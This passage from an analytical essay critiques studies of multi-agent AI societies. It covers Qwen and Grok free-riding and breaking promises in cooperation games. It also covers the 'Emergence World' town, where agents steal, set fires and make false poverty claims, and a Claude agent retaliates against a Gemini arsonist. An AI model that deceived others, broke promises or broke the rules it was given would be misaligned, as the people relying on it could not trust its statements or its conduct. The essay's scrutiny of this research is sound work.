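Messages alone accounted for more than half of the rise. A manager from another model family brought Qwen close to full cooperation, even without a cooperative majority. These managers did not punish or reward anyone, so their messages or the possibility of punishment may have been enough. Qwen's compliance under a manager is therefore weak evidence that it adopted a norm. Qwen also kept breaking promises about how much it would give, even when it contributed more.

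Removing the manager from the mixed groups gives a better test:

| Group, with messages but no manager | Free riders in it | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Four Claudes and Qwen** | Qwen | 99.5 |
| **All families except Qwen** | Grok | 99.5 |
| **All except Gemini** | Qwen and Grok | 90.0 |
| **All except DeepSeek** | Qwen and Grok | 86.5 |
| **All except Grok** | Qwen | 85.5 |
| **All except GPT-4o** | Qwen and Grok | 84.0 |
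| **All except Claude** | Qwen and Grok | 80.5 |

The paper concludes that a group without a manager can withstand one free rider but not two. Cooperation held up in two groups with a single free rider, and in every group that included both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. But cooperation also fell, to 85.5 per cent, in the group without Grok, which doesn't fit the conclusion because Qwen was the only free rider there.

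The average contribution rate in that group was 85.5 per cent, so if the other four members always contributed, Qwen did so in only 27.5 per cent of rounds, since (4 × 100 + 27.5)/5 = 85.5. On the same assumption, Qwen and Grok averaged between 51 and 75 per cent in the groups that contained both. Qwen kept contributing alongside four Claudes but apparently not alongside one Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek, so the identity of the peers may matter as much as the number of free riders. Each of these groups had only two trials, so even large differences could be due to chance.

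Revealing the agents' model names did not change cooperation, although names clearly affected style and answers in the other experiments. Cooperation was already near 100 per cent, so the names could have raised it only slightly.

Seyedin and colleagues report that same-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections, while mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. They infer that diversity helps groups to change leaders, but the evidence for a difference is weak. If same-model groups replaced managers at the same rate as mixed ones, 27 independent elections would still pass without a change about 10 per cent of the time.

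### Fifteen days in a simulated town

All these experiments are short and simple. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) let ten agents live in a simulated town for up to 15 days. The agents could talk, write, vote on laws and trade credits, which they needed to recharge their energy and stay alive. They could also punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited this. Four towns each ran on a different model, and a fifth mixed all four models.

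All ten agents survived in both the Claude town, which had no recorded crimes, and the Gemini town, which had 683. The Grok agents committed 183 crimes and all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes but neglected their survival and died within a week. In the mixed town, three agents survived.

To see whether company changed the models, Akkil and colleagues compared the share of each model's actions that broke the rules:

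| Model | Agents in mixed town | Violations in mixed town | Rate, mixed (%) | Rate, own town (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 3 | 219 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 3 | 10 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2 | 3 | 0.04 | 0 |

Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" for the idea that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. By far the largest change was an improvement in Grok, whose rate in the mixed group fell to about a tenth of its rate among its own copies, but public attention went to the tiny change in Claude.

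### Did Claude turn to crime?

*Emergence World*, an announcement by Emergence AI, reports that Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves took up intimidation and theft in a town shared with agents from other models. The announcement suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Desmarais (2026) repeated the claim that Claude agents had contributed to the crime in a Euronews article, *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*.

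The two Claude agents rarely broke the rules, according to the paper's table of violations by agent. One of them, Kade, committed three violations in 4,122 actions, about 1 per cent of the 237 in the table. The other committed none. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216, or 91 per cent.

Kade's three violations all came on the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the public library twice each. Kade threatened Flora once and tried to steal Flora's credits twice. This looks like retaliation against one offender. If Kade had adopted its neighbours' norms, it would probably have attacked others too, and kept doing so.

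It isn't clear that Kade's violation rate changed. In the Claude town, the agent with Kade's role took 1,826 actions without a violation. At Kade's rate in the mixed town, 1,826 independent actions would include no violations about 26 per cent of the time. Nobody in the Claude town burned down houses, so Kade had nothing to retaliate against there.

Dishonesty among Claude agents changed in the opposite direction. The researchers checked agents' statements against the town's records and confirmed 18 false claims of poverty in the Claude town, the most of any town. One claim sent to five agents counts five times, so there were fewer than 18 separate incidents. In the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) called Claude the safest model but did not mention these false claims. In the mixed town, the researchers confirmed 12 deceptions, none of them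 by Claude agents. The numbers are too small to show either that the other models corrupted Claude, as the three violations might suggest, or that they made it more honest, as the absence of confirmed lies might suggest.

### Grok's improvement and the limits of one run

Grok's fall from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent is a much larger change, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that law-abiding neighbours restrained it. That is possible, but the agents' roles differed too. Grok played all ten roles in its own town but only three in the mixed town. These included the agent that threw the first punch in the Grok town, but Gemini played the other two agents in those early fights, one of which was a "conflict mediator" whose instructions called for physical confrontations. Grok may have behaved better because it no longer had those two roles, or because fewer of its neighbours hit back.

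The paper argues that violations depend on the model rather than the role. Its best example is Kade's role, in which Claude committed violations in 0.07 per cent of actions in the mixed town and Grok did so in 3.6 per cent in the Grok town. But the two agents were also in different towns. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town differed widely too, with rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent, so the model is far from a complete explanation.

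The prompts told agents that they could gain influence by punching and intimidating others, but said in the same passage that physical violence was criminal. The experiment therefore measures how models resolve conflicting instructions as well as how they respond to their neighbours.

The counts are also inconsistent. The announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's table adds up to 237. The table lists 28 acts of arson by Flora, while the paper's account of Kade's retaliation mentions 56. The paper suggests that crime there may have levelled off because the agents developed some restraint. Emergence AI says it levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler explanation.

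Each town's figures come from a single run. The researchers ran every town several times and report that the general outcome stayed the same while the numbers varied, but they don't say by how much. They present the results as illustrations, not causal claims about the models. They could test for normative drift by rotating the roles among the models over many runs and varying only the number of Gemini agents. If Claude agents then began to harm agents that had done nothing to them, and did so more often as the number of Gemini agents grew, retaliation would not explain the harm.
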